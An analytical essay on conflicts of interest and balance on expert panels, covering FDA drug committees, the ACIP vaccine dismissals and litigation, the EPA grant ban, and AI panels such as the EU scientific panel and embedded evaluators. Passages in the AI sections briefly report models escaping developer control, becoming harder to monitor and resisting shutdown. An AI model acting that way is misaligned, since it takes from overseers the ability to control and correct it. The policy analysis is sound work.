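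A panel without waivers may still include members with ties. The FDA granted 201 appearance authorisations across 385 meetings between 2008 and 2014, according to a study that GAO cites. Zuckerman describes a meeting on whether the contraceptive pill Yaz was too risky to stay on sale. Some members had once had extensive ties to its maker, Bayer, but needed no waivers because the ties were too old to count. She believes their votes kept the pill on the market.

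FDA officials considered word of mouth the most effective way to recruit members, but it mostly reaches people existing members already know. To widen the pool, GAO suggested in its earlier audit that FDA look harder for retired experts, university staff, and specialists in statistics and epidemiology. A statistician who works across many diseases may have no ties to the companies in any one of them, and would also help with the weakness Zuckerman describes.

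### Countries that do not grant waivers

In 2013 the Searle Civil Justice Institute compared nine drug review systems and reported that the European Union, the United Kingdom, China, Japan and India did not let conflicted members take part, while the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand allowed exceptions. In Australia the rest of the committee decided whether to make an exception, which spared officials the decision but left members to judge a colleague.

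The European Union's committee was the only one of the nine whose decisions the institute classed as binding, so a strict rule is especially important there.

The strictness of a ban on waivers depends on how the regulator defines a conflict. A regulator that counts only current shareholdings and grants no waivers could have more panel members with ties than one that counts every tie from the past five years and grants many waivers. The institute's comparison therefore cannot show which countries had more independent panels.

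### Excluding only members with ties to the sponsor

Regulators could also exclude members for some kinds of ties but not others. Genevieve Kanter, who published her 2014 study of exclusive ties as Pham-Kanter, presented new evidence for this approach at a conference session in January 2026 (American Economic Association, *Expertise, Regulatory Incentives, and Oversight in Health Care*, 2026).

She followed the same panel members across 21 years of FDA drug meetings and compared how they voted with and without a tie to the company under review.

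Members with ties to the sponsor were 15 percentage points more likely to vote in its favour than members with no ties. Members with ties to competitors voted no differently from those with no ties. A larger share of members with sponsor ties also made a favourable majority more likely, while the share with competitor ties had no effect. Kanter concludes that the FDA could reduce bias by limiting sponsor ties alone.

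This is better evidence than a comparison of different people because it largely rules out the possibility that companies hire those who already like new drugs. It fits her earlier finding on exclusive ties but conflicts with the FDA-funded study of votes from 2001 to 2008, which found members with sponsor ties slightly less favourable than their colleagues, though the difference was not significant.

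The bias was concentrated in votes on matters other than approval, such as the safety of drugs already on sale. Members with industry ties decided one such vote at the 2005 painkiller meeting. An agency with limited time should therefore screen members at least as carefully for safety reviews as for reviews of new drugs.

If each member of an eleven-person panel is equally likely to vote yes or no, making one member 15 percentage points more likely to vote yes raises the chance of a favourable result by about 4 points. Making three members that much more likely to vote yes raises it by about 11.

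Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, reach a compatible result with a different method. They collected members' ties from journal articles and government records, then used a statistical model to estimate each member's skill and bias separately. Ties were associated with more favourable votes and also with greater skill. Removing the ties would change the chance of a vote for a drug only slightly. If both estimates are right, excluding every member with ties would reduce bias slightly but also lose some skill.

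Excluding only members with ties to the sponsor would keep most conflicted experts on the panels. Of the conflicts the FDA waived between 2002 and 2012, only 24.5% involved the sponsor, so about three-quarters of the members concerned could have stayed under this rule. Some competitor ties would still justify exclusion. A consultant to the maker of the only rival drug has an obvious reason to vote no, and she might act on it even if competitor ties have no effect on average.

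Without a new law, the FDA could refuse almost all waivers for members with ties to the sponsor and grant them more readily to members who have worked for one of several competitors. Section 208 disqualifies members with either kind of tie, but the need test already lets staff consider the type of interest a member has.

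## Balancing the membership

An agency that excludes a conflicted expert also loses what she knows. It can instead let people with interests take part, but balance the panel so that no single interest or viewpoint dominates. The FDA does a little of this by seating consumer and industry representatives beside its scientists.

### What the law requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most committees that advise US federal agencies. It requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in terms of the points of view its members represent and the functions the committee performs. A panel of heart surgeons with a wide range of views could meet the first requirement but would still be a poor choice to judge a vaccine. The Act also forbids inappropriate influence by special interests or by the official who appoints the members.

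The Act gives no formula for a fair balance, and courts have disagreed about whether they can enforce that balance. In 2008 a federal appeals court in California found no usable standard for judging the balance of a trade committee. In 2020 the First Circuit, the appeals court in Boston, decided that judges could review an agency's choices. Brian Murphy, a federal trial judge, relied on that ruling in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). He explains that an agency may strike many balances, and the court asks only whether the one it chose is fair given the committee's function.

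Under government-wide regulations, an agency should also consider whom the committee's advice could affect, search widely for candidates, and appoint people with relevant qualifications. Until December 2025, it had to write a "membership balance plan" for each committee.

The Act applies only to bodies that give advice. In 2025 the Supreme Court observed that a panel on preventive healthcare had stopped being an advisory committee when Congress made its recommendations binding. Murphy then asked, in a *Scheduling Order* (2026), whether the Act still covered a similar committee on vaccines. The parties agreed that it did, because a government official must adopt that committee's recommendations before they take effect. But the Court's remark means that the duty to balance a panel may disappear when its recommendations become binding, which is when a biased vote is hardest to correct. A legislature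 that gives a panel a binding vote should therefore write a balance rule into the same law.

### What balance does to a panel's mistakes

Suppose a panel of eleven decides by majority, and each impartial member judges a drug correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. Suppose also that one member consults for the sponsor and always votes yes, and another consults for a rival and always votes no.

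| Panel | Good drugs rejected | Bad drugs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven impartial members | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Ten impartial members, one certain yes | 4.7% | 15.0% |
| Nine impartial members, one certain yes, one certain no | 9.9% | 9.9% |

Adding the rival's consultant stops the panel from favouring the sponsor, but does not make it more accurate. If half the drugs are good, the second and third panels make mistakes equally often. The two consultants cancel each other out, so the other nine members decide.

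Two impartial experts would be better than two opposed consultants, if the agency can find them. But two replacements who knew so little that they voted at random would be worse than the consultants, raising the error rate to 12.3%. Balance is therefore most useful in a small field where almost every expert has a client. It also helps the discussion more than the vote, since even a member whose vote is predictable may point out something the others have missed.

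### Three ways to balance a panel

An agency can give an interest group's representative a seat without a vote, as the FDA does with industry representatives. They can answer questions about how companies develop and make drugs, and also try to persuade the voting members. Researchers have studied panel members' votes in detail, but none seems to have studied whether an industry representative's presence changes them.

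Another way is to give votes to people with opposing interests. Pairing a consultant to the sponsor with a consultant to its competitor may not offset the sponsor's advantage, because in Kanter's latest study only sponsor ties made a difference to votes. Consumer representatives may not provide balance either, since many are active in groups that drug companies fund.

The agency can also balance the interests of a single member by choosing an expert who has worked for several rival companies. Pham-Kanter's estimate for such members was too imprecise to show that they are less biased than members who work only for the sponsor. This approach needs no extra seats, and specialists with several clients are easier to find than those with none.

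All of this evidence comes from panels that the FDA assembled for other reasons. A direct test would compare the judgments of panels that an agency had deliberately balanced with those of panels chosen by excluding experts with conflicts.

### Industry representatives and expert panels at the FDA

In April 2025 the head of the FDA announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees wherever the law allowed. According to GAO, he cited low public trust and said he wanted to reduce perceived industry influence and avoid potential conflicts.

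The change could not affect vote counts, because these representatives do not vote. It also removed the members whose interests were easiest to see, while consultants with waivers could still vote. It may have improved the committees' public image, but it did little about the ties most likely to affect results.

The law also limits how far the FDA can go, because it calls for drug panels to include an industry representative from outside the companies directly affected. That may be why one still attended the camizestrant meeting a year later. If some committees lose their representative and others keep one, researchers could compare how discussions and votes change in the two groups, but the FDA now holds so few meetings that this would take years.

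The "expert panels" that the FDA convened in 2025 fall outside the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so the Act does not require the FDA to balance them, and GAO left them out of its audit.

Expert panels that aren't subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced membership, can still affect decisions. One discussed hormone treatment for menopause in July 2025, and that November the government cited it among the reasons for removing the most serious warnings from those drugs. An agency that can choose between a balanced committee and an unregulated panel can avoid the balance requirement whenever it expects the committee to disagree. Congress could prevent this by applying the Act to any group of outside experts whose views an agency cites to support a decision.

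### How the US vaccine committee lost all its members

Officials can also use concern about conflicts to justify replacing a panel. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, on who should receive which vaccines. Once the CDC adopts a recommendation, insurers generally have to cover the vaccine at no cost to the patient.

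On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing opponent of many vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the committee. He had told senators that it was "plagued" with conflicts and that 97% of its members had them.

The figure does not describe the committee he dismissed. In *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees* (2025), Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie traced it to a 2000 congressional report about a single vaccine. Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* traces it instead to a 2009 audit of disclosure forms from all of the CDC's advisory bodies. That audit was about omissions from the forms, and a member can leave a box blank without having a conflict.

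Kanter and colleagues measured the actual rate, using members' disclosures for 99 voting meetings between 2000 and 2024. These are the average shares of voting members who reported each kind of interest:

| Reported interest | 2000–2007 | 2008–2015 | 2016–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any conflict | 27.8% | 13.1% | 6.2% |
| Research support | 17.1% | 12.6% | 4.9% |
| Consulting | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
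| Shares, royalties or ownership | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Kennedy's concern would have been more reasonable in 2000, when the rate of reported conflicts was 43%. By the end of the period it had fallen to 5%. Meetings in the most recent years had about 14 voting members, so an average of fewer than one per meeting had a reported conflict. Most of the remaining conflicts were research support, which members often have because they are experts in the field.

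Like other disclosure data, these omit anything members failed to report. They may also overstate the problem, because they include past relationships that would not have barred anyone from voting. ACIP's rules already required members to stay out of discussions and votes on any product in which they had a current conflict. The dismissed members described their committee as among the "most stringent and transparent" in the government, according to Fierce Pharma's *Conflicts of interest at CDC's ACIP were at 'historic low'*.

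Even at several times the measured rate, removing conflicted members one by one would have left most of the committee in place.

### The March 2026 order

Kennedy announced the first replacements two days after the dismissals. Murphy found that appointments to ACIP had usually taken about two years. The CDC would send out a broad call for candidates, collect references along with conflict-of-interest and ethics forms, and have a steering committee review the applicants. Even on the most generous reading of the evidence, Kennedy's process took less than four months and reached few people.

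In December 2025 the new committee voted 8–3 to end its long-standing recommendation that all newborns be vaccinated against hepatitis B, and to leave the choice to parents if the mother had tested negative for the virus. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups, which were already suing over an earlier change to vaccine policy, added the new appointments and votes to their case.

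On 16 March 2026 Murphy suspended the appointments of 13 members and all the votes the new committee had taken. He concluded that the committee probably violated the balance requirement. Only six of its 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, and he had simply assumed that the two newest were qualified. The others included a psychiatrist, an emergency doctor and a professor of operations management. In his view, most members were not vaccine experts and so did not represent a different side of the debate among those experts.

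The ruling therefore rests mainly on the second kind of balance, whether members could perform the committee's function, and on the abandoned selection process. Murphy did not decide whether Kennedy had exerted inappropriate influence as the appointing authority, although that part of the Act seems closest to the medical groups' complaint. The ruling also did not depend on whether the old members had conflicts.

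Murphy also rejected both sides' proposed remedies. The medical groups wanted him to ban the new committee from meeting. The government said that if he found a problem, he should suspend only as many members as needed to restore balance. He thought this would amount to choosing the committee himself.

### The appeal

The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 appointments. It had told the trial court that the new committee was fairly balanced, but its appeal concerns what a court may review and what it may order. In *Reply Brief for Federal Defendants-Appellants* (2026), Woodward and Zorn of the Justice Department make three main arguments:

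- Appointing someone to a committee is a personnel choice, which courts cannot review as they would a regulation.
- Any harm to the medical groups comes from the vaccine recommendations, which they can challenge separately. The groups do not ask for seats on the committee, so its membership alone does not injure them.
- The order gives a judge continuing control over a government committee and is broader than necessary, since other parts of the ruling already suspend the disputed recommendations.

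The medical groups reply in the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Plaintiffs' Response Brief* (2026) that the government no longer claims the committee is balanced. They argue that Kennedy ignored the expertise requirements in the committee's charter and balance plan. If the government wins, they say, he could reinstate the same people and use them to justify changes he already wants. They also deny that the order stops the committee from working, saying Kennedy has always been free to appoint qualified members through a lawful process.

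Woodward and Zorn respond that this freedom is of little use, because a lawyer for the medical groups said in an interview that the groups would act if Kennedy made more appointments.

Judges at the First Circuit hearing on 6 October 2026 seemed uneasy about the order, Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*. Chief Judge David Barron said the order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified, and that it was hard to tell what harm the remedy was meant to address. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

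The government has a reasonable point about the remedy. If suspending the recommendations already prevents the harm, a court needs a further reason to suspend the people who made them. But the government's alternative would leave an unbalanced committee in place while opponents challenged its recommendations one at a time, and each recommendation could influence doctors and parents before a court ruled on it. The further reason could be that an unlawfully chosen committee is likely to keep producing unlawful advice, and Murphy could have said so more clearly.

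Meanwhile, the country has no working vaccine committee. ACIP had cancelled two meetings by the time of the hearing, and it has made no new recommendations for the winter respiratory season. A charter issued in June 2026 narrows its role in recommending vaccines, according to *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) in IDSA Reporter, which is published by one of the groups that sued. The health department is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December.

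### The EPA's ban on its own grant holders

The First Circuit ruling that Murphy relied on came from a dispute at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In October 2017 its head, Scott Pruitt, barred scientists who held EPA research grants from serving on the agency's advisory committees, so members with grants had to give up either the grant or the seat. He said the ban would make the committees more independent.

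The concern had some basis, since a scientist who depends on an agency for funding may hesitate to criticise it. But the ban did not cover scientists funded by companies the EPA regulates, and it exempted grants to state, tribal and local governments.

A one-sided ban can change a panel's advice even if no member's funding affects her judgment. Suppose half of the experts in a large field hold agency grants, and 80% of grant holders favour a tighter pollution limit, compared with 40% of the others. If the agency chose a panel of eleven at random from the whole field, a majority would support the tighter limit about 75% of the time. If it chose only from those without grants, a majority would do so about 25% of the time. An official could therefore change the likely advice this much by deciding which kind of money counts as a conflict, though the example doesn't show which panel would be right.

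Courts objected mainly to the EPA's failure to explain its ban on grant holders. In February 2020 a federal judge in New York ruled that the agency had given no adequate reason for abandoning its earlier policy of letting them serve. In March the First Circuit revived a lawsuit that a lower court had dismissed. An appeals court in Washington reached a conclusion similar to the New York judge's in April, and the EPA gave up the ban. None of these courts said that an agency could never exclude its grant holders, so a better-explained ban might have survived.

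The EPA case was easier for a court than the ACIP case because Pruitt had issued a written directive that judges could review, and the plaintiffs included scientists whom it kept off the committees. Woodward and Zorn use both differences to argue that the medical groups' case should fail. If the First Circuit agrees, officials who replace a committee will be harder to challenge if they issue no written rule.

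### Telling a neutral rule from a selective one

Kennedy and Pruitt both described what they were doing as protecting independence, so the stated purpose is a poor guide. It is more useful to compare how each decision worked. The FDA's withdrawn 2008 procedure had its own faults, but it provides a contrast:

| | FDA procedure, 2008 | EPA ban, 2017 | ACIP dismissals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counted as a conflict | Interests in the sponsor or its competitors | EPA grants, but not company funding | No individual test |
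| Who lost a seat | Members whose own interests failed the test | Every member who kept a grant | All 17 members |
| For how long | One meeting | As long as the grant lasted | Permanently |
| How replacements qualified | The same test | The same test, which company-funded scientists could pass | A shortened process without the usual screening |

The last row is the most revealing. An official who sincerely objects to conflicts will check that the new members have fewer before appointing them. If nobody checks, or the rule overlooks the interests the new members are likely to have, independence was probably not the main aim.

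It also matters who judges conflicts of interest. According to American Action Forum's *Federal Advisory Committees*, agency heads can dismiss committee members, but ethics committees have traditionally judged whether members have conflicts. Separating the two jobs makes it harder to remove a member for her opinions and call it a conflict. At the FDA, the health secretary and the agency head can also appoint members without the usual call for nominations, so the same official could dismiss a member and choose the replacement.

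A new government may have legitimate reasons to want different advisers. It can say so and appoint them as members' terms end, subject to the balance requirement. If it cites conflicts of interest as the reason, it should be able to name the conflicted members, state their interests, and explain why recusing them from particular votes would not be enough.

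## Expert panels that judge AI capability and risk

Governments and companies have begun asking experts whether an AI system has become too capable or too dangerous for the ordinary rules. A group that judges whether a system has reached a stated level of capability or risk is an AI threshold panel. Few exist so far, and some related bodies only advise, or exist only in draft laws:

| Body | Who appoints it | What it judges | What follows |
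|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Whether a general-purpose AI model poses a serious risk | Officials have two weeks to decide whether to act |
| OpenAI–Microsoft panel | Not announced | Whether OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence | Payments and rights between the companies change (apparently dropped in April 2026) |
| UN scientific panel | UN General Assembly | The state of knowledge about AI | Nothing automatic |
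| Evaluators under US bills | The federal government | Whether a model is dangerous | The government could block the model |
| Evaluators invited by companies | Anthropic or OpenAI | The safety of the company's own models | Nothing automatic |

### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has special rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025), a panel of up to 60 outside experts advises the office. The Commission chooses the experts through an open call and appoints them for renewable two-year terms. It appointed the first 60 on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

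The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". It can do so when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. Article 90 of the Act also allows an alert about a model that seems capable enough to fall under the stricter rules for "systemic risk". An alert goes through four steps:

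1. Panel members draft it, giving their reasons.
2. A majority of the panel's members vote for it.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when it has a complete alert.
4. The office either closes the alert or, after informing a board of member states' representatives, takes measures against the model's provider.

Those measures can be severe. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, 3% is €1.5 billion.

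An alert is advisory, since the AI Office must make a decision on it but doesn't have to agree with it. Under the regulation, the office must give reasons if it refuses the panel's request for a company's documents, but not if it closes an alert.

### When a recusal counts as a vote against

An alert needs the votes of a majority of all the panel's members, which is 31 when all 60 seats are filled. Abstaining therefore has the same effect as voting no. So does recusing a member, unless the panel's rules of procedure exclude recused members from the total.

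Suppose an alert needs 31 votes from a 60-member panel, and each member independently has a 55% chance of supporting it. If all 60 vote, the alert passes about 74% of the time. If ten members don't vote because of their company ties and the threshold stays at 31, it passes only about 20% of the time. Requiring a majority of the remaining 50 instead would raise the chance to just over 70%. Excluding members with company ties to keep industry from blocking alerts could therefore make alerts less likely to pass if the threshold isn't adjusted.

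The panel may also vote by "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline. A recused member's silence could then help the alert pass. The effect of a recusal depends on the voting rules as much as on the conflict rules.

### Influence before the vote

A single vote seldom decides the result on a panel of 60. If each member is as likely to vote yes as no, it does so about 10% of the time, compared with 25% on a panel of 11.

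The members who prepare the panel's work have more influence than those who only vote on it. For each task, the Commission, in consultation with the panel's chair, may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. If a third of the panel agrees, the rapporteur can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a company. Only the rapporteur and contributors may read them, so the other 57 members have to rely on what those three report. A conflict of interest among the three could therefore matter much more than one among the other members. The regulation lists possible conflicts among the factors to consider when choosing them.

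Members may also draft an alert on their own initiative, but the Commission pays only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so an expert who spends weeks documenting a danger the office had not asked about works unpaid.

### The EU panel's conflict rules

Members may not be employed by a provider of AI systems or have a contract with one during their term. They also fill in a declaration of interests, which the AI Office publishes. The form comes with the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), and in several ways it asks for more than the FDA's forms do:

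| | EU scientific panel | FDA drug committees |
|---|---|---|
| Past work | Five years | Usually 12 months |
| Family | Spouse, children of any age and parents | Mainly spouse and minor children |
| Public positions | Testimony, and posts in which the expert defended an opinion | Paid testimony, speaking and writing |
| What the public sees | Every member's declaration | Waivers, but not appearance authorisations |
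| Checks on what members report | Officials look at public sources such as publications | Officials rely on members' reports |

Members must declare shares worth more than €10,000 in one company, or 5% of its voting rights. No fixed amount of shares disqualifies anyone, because the ban covers only jobs and contracts. Officials decide case by case whether a declared interest is a conflict. If it is, they can reject the expert, or appoint her but exclude her from particular meetings, drafts or votes.

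The ban on contracts is harder to apply than it looks. The call for candidates rules out any contractual relationship with a provider, which taken literally would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription. The regulation more sensibly limits the ban to relationships that could affect the expert's independence, but this leaves officials to decide which contracts count. The ban also doesn't clearly cover contracts held by a member's employer. The form should reveal many of those, since it covers support to the research organisation where the member works.

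Neither document limits the jobs that members may take once their term ends.

Under Article 68 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the AI Office must "actively manage and prevent" conflicts of interest. It does this partly through the panel's secretariat, which it runs jointly with the Commission's research centre. The AI Office therefore helps decide who may work on the alerts it receives. Similarly, the FDA's drug centre chooses the experts for its own meetings.

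The Commission publicly distinguished between industry ties when it appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as an unpaid envoy for industrial AI, a post outside the panel. He agreed to suspend his seats on the advisory boards of Google Cloud and the AI company C3.ai, Euronews (2026) reported. The Commission saw no conflict in his role at Siemens, although some lawmakers said that Siemens had tried to weaken the AI Act. If it applied the same standard to panel members, it would treat a tie to a company that sells AI models as a more serious conflict than a tie to a large industrial company with views on how to regulate those models.

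### Who sits on the EU panel and what it has done

Most members work at universities, and the others at public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës. The University of Cambridge notes that five of the 60 members, including the chair, are current or former members of one Cambridge research centre. People who have worked together may share assumptions, though this link is not a financial tie.

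At least four-fifths of the panel's members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and no country may have more than three. Eleven of the current members come from elsewhere, one below the limit. These limits give the panel a wide geographical spread but shrink the pool of eligible experts. If a small country has only two specialists in AI-assisted cyberattacks and both consult for a provider, the Commission cannot choose another from a country that already has three members.

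The AI Act scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about AI models that had escaped their developers' control. It then suggested questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

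The Commission's account of the panel's work up to 25 November mentions no qualified alert. The AI Office did not need one to send its first formal requests for information to AI companies, which Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates to 24 August. So far the panel has had its influence through suggestions to officials. These require no majority, so a conflict rule that applied only to votes would not have covered them.

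### Should the EU panel have members with industry ties?

Two years before the Commission chose the panel, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) urged it to accept no conflicts of interest. ICCL's letter *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) argues that AI companies have spent heavily on universities and think tanks to influence regulators indirectly, and that officials can't manage conflicts in such a field. The letter adds that a company could ask a court to overturn a decision because the panel was not impartial, which ICCL says had happened in a European pharmaceutical case that March.

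Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* takes the opposite view, that some members may have industry ties if enough others have none and the panel is impartial as a group. It argues that the best people in AI often have some contact with industry, through research grants, policy work or contracts to test models for weaknesses.

The disagreement depends largely on how many good experts have no ties, and neither side offers a count. ICCL's letter quotes a US antitrust official who found it "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert", but it also tells the Commission that finding 60 experts without ties will not be difficult, because European governments fund the best academics. However, many researchers have both public and company funding.

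The legal argument is stronger, and it applies to balancing a panel's views as well as to excluding members with conflicts. A court that looks at one member's contract may give no weight to another member's offsetting views.

### The panel that would have verified AGI

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to let experts decide whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a question worth billions of dollars to both companies. Their partnership had long included a clause that changed Microsoft's rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is hard to apply in a contract. A 2023 agreement reportedly used a financial test instead, which OpenAI would meet when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits, according to Willison (2026), in *Tracking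 the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

Under the new terms, OpenAI would declare AGI and an "independent expert panel" would verify the declaration, Microsoft (2025) announced. Verification would have had three main effects:

- OpenAI would have stopped sharing its revenue with Microsoft, apart from payments already owed.
- Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, though it could have kept using the models until 2032.
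- Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which were otherwise due to expire in 2030.

This was the closest thing to a binding trigger for any of these bodies. It also gave OpenAI and Microsoft opposite interests. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so for every $100 that OpenAI no longer had to pay it, Microsoft would have lost $100 in revenue and regained at most about $27 through its stake. An expert therefore had a reason to say yes if they held shares in OpenAI and no if they held shares in Microsoft.

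Microsoft's announcement did not cover who would choose the experts, how many there would be or which ties would disqualify them. The choice of experts could easily have decided the answer, because the definition is so open to interpretation. Two honest experts might agree on everything a system could do and still disagree about whether that amounted to "most economically valuable work".

The arrangement seems to have lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed, but in April they amended the agreement again. According to Microsoft and OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

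Willison, The Verge and the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) all concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. They had to infer this, because Microsoft's announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. The inference is strong for the payments and the exclusive rights, but less certain for the confidential research methods, which the announcement does not discuss.

Microsoft said that the amendment offered greater predictability, and dates are easier to plan around than a panel's view of what counts as general intelligence. Two companies that are only dividing money can use a date instead of a panel's judgment, but a regulator worried about what a model can do still needs someone to examine the model.

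### The UN panel and the US bills

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions. In its preliminary report, the panel warned that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control, and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, according to Rudaw. No regulator has to act on the report, so a biased member could affect public opinion but not a particular company's product. One of the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also sits on the EU panel. If the EU panel considered an alert on a subject the UN report covers, he could be judging evidence he has already assessed in public.

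In the United States, members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced models, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes them. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- **FRONTIER Act** (Representative Lori Trahan): it would set no binding federal safety standards.
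- **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff): companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act** (a discussion draft): government evaluators would work inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Evaluations under these proposals could stop a product, as an FDA decision can. If the evaluators were federal employees, section 208 would cover a job they were negotiating with the company but not one they only hoped for. Someone who spends a year inside a company could start hoping for a job there. If the regulator instead asked outside experts for advice, the law requiring balanced advisory committees would normally apply, but it might not if the experts' verdict were binding.

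### Evaluators who depend on access

AI companies already let some outsiders examine their unreleased models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which names METR and three other assessors: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

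| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

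A delay could matter more than a redaction, because a report published a month late may come out after the company has released the model, when a warning is much less useful. Readers can at least see that something is missing from a redacted page.

A bank regulator can send in its examiners even if the bank disliked their last report, but METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have them. An evaluator that loses access to unreleased models has much less to report and less to offer its funders and staff, so it has a reason not to offend the company even if it takes no money from it. A medical specialist who hopes for more consulting work has a similar incentive, but the specialist can find patients through other clinics, while only Anthropic can give access to its unreleased models.

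Evaluators also face pressures in the other direction. An evaluator that misses an obvious danger loses its reputation, which is its main asset. Having several hosts may also make it less dependent on each one, although the FDA evidence on experts with several clients is too imprecise to show that this works.

The Irish Times (2026) reported that the European Commission has hired METR and other specialists to help its officials recognise signs that models are escaping human oversight. METR therefore advises a regulator on companies whose cooperation METR needs. The Commission benefits because few organisations have seen as much of these companies from the inside. But a regulator that relies on such advice should know when each of the adviser's access agreements with the companies ends and who can renew it. The AI Office has at least held a workshop on the general question of how qualified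 and independent outside evaluators need to be (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

### The ties that matter in AI

Some ties in AI work much as they do in medicine, while others have no close equivalent there. The last column gives the rules for members of the EU panel:

| Tie | Why the verdict could matter to the expert | EU rule |
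|---|---|---|
| Shares | Restrictions on a model could lower their price | Declare above €10,000 or 5% of votes |
| Jobs | She may want to return to a company or join one | No job with a provider during the term; declare the past five years |
| Research grants and computing credits | Her work may depend on the company's support | Declare the past five years, including support to her institution |
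| Money from philanthropies | Her funder may have a public position on AI risk | Declare, since the form covers nonprofit bodies |
| Published forecasts | The verdict may prove her right or wrong | Declare only in some cases |

On an FDA panel, a yes vote nearly always helps the company under review, so a panelist who owns its shares has a reason to vote yes. On an AI panel, the effect of a yes vote depends on what it triggers. A finding that a model is dangerous could keep it off the market, so the developer's shareholders would want a no vote. A finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would have ended its payments to Microsoft, so OpenAI's shareholders would have wanted a yes vote. An official needs to know what a verdict will trigger before she can tell which way a panelist's shares are likely to bias him.

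Shares in a competitor create an equally ambiguous incentive. Blocking one company's model helps its rivals, unless they are about to release a similar model and expect the same treatment. Small indirect holdings are almost impossible to avoid, so a rule that disqualified people for them would leave almost nobody to appoint. The Irish Times observes that a sizeable part of the world economy now has a stake in AI paying off, including many ordinary pension funds.

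AI companies want to hire the people who can test the most advanced models. The EU panel's term is only two years, so a member may well be thinking about her next job while she serves.

**Grants and computing credits.** Credits let a researcher use a company's computers or models for free, and some experiments are unaffordable without them. Because credits may never appear in her bank account, she could easily overlook them on a form that covered only income. The EU form covers "non-monetary support", which should include credits.

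**Philanthropies.** Some foundations that consider advanced AI a grave danger fund research on that danger. Their grantees may feel pressure to find that a model has crossed a threshold, the opposite of the pressure that people funded by the company may feel. A foundation gains no money from the panel's finding and is not a party to the matter, so the two American legal tests would usually not cover this tie. As with company advisers, the money may not have changed anyone's mind, because foundations tend to fund people who already share their concerns.

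**Forecasts.** Many AI researchers have published predictions of when systems will reach a given level. One common way to score a prediction is the Brier score, where lower is better:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

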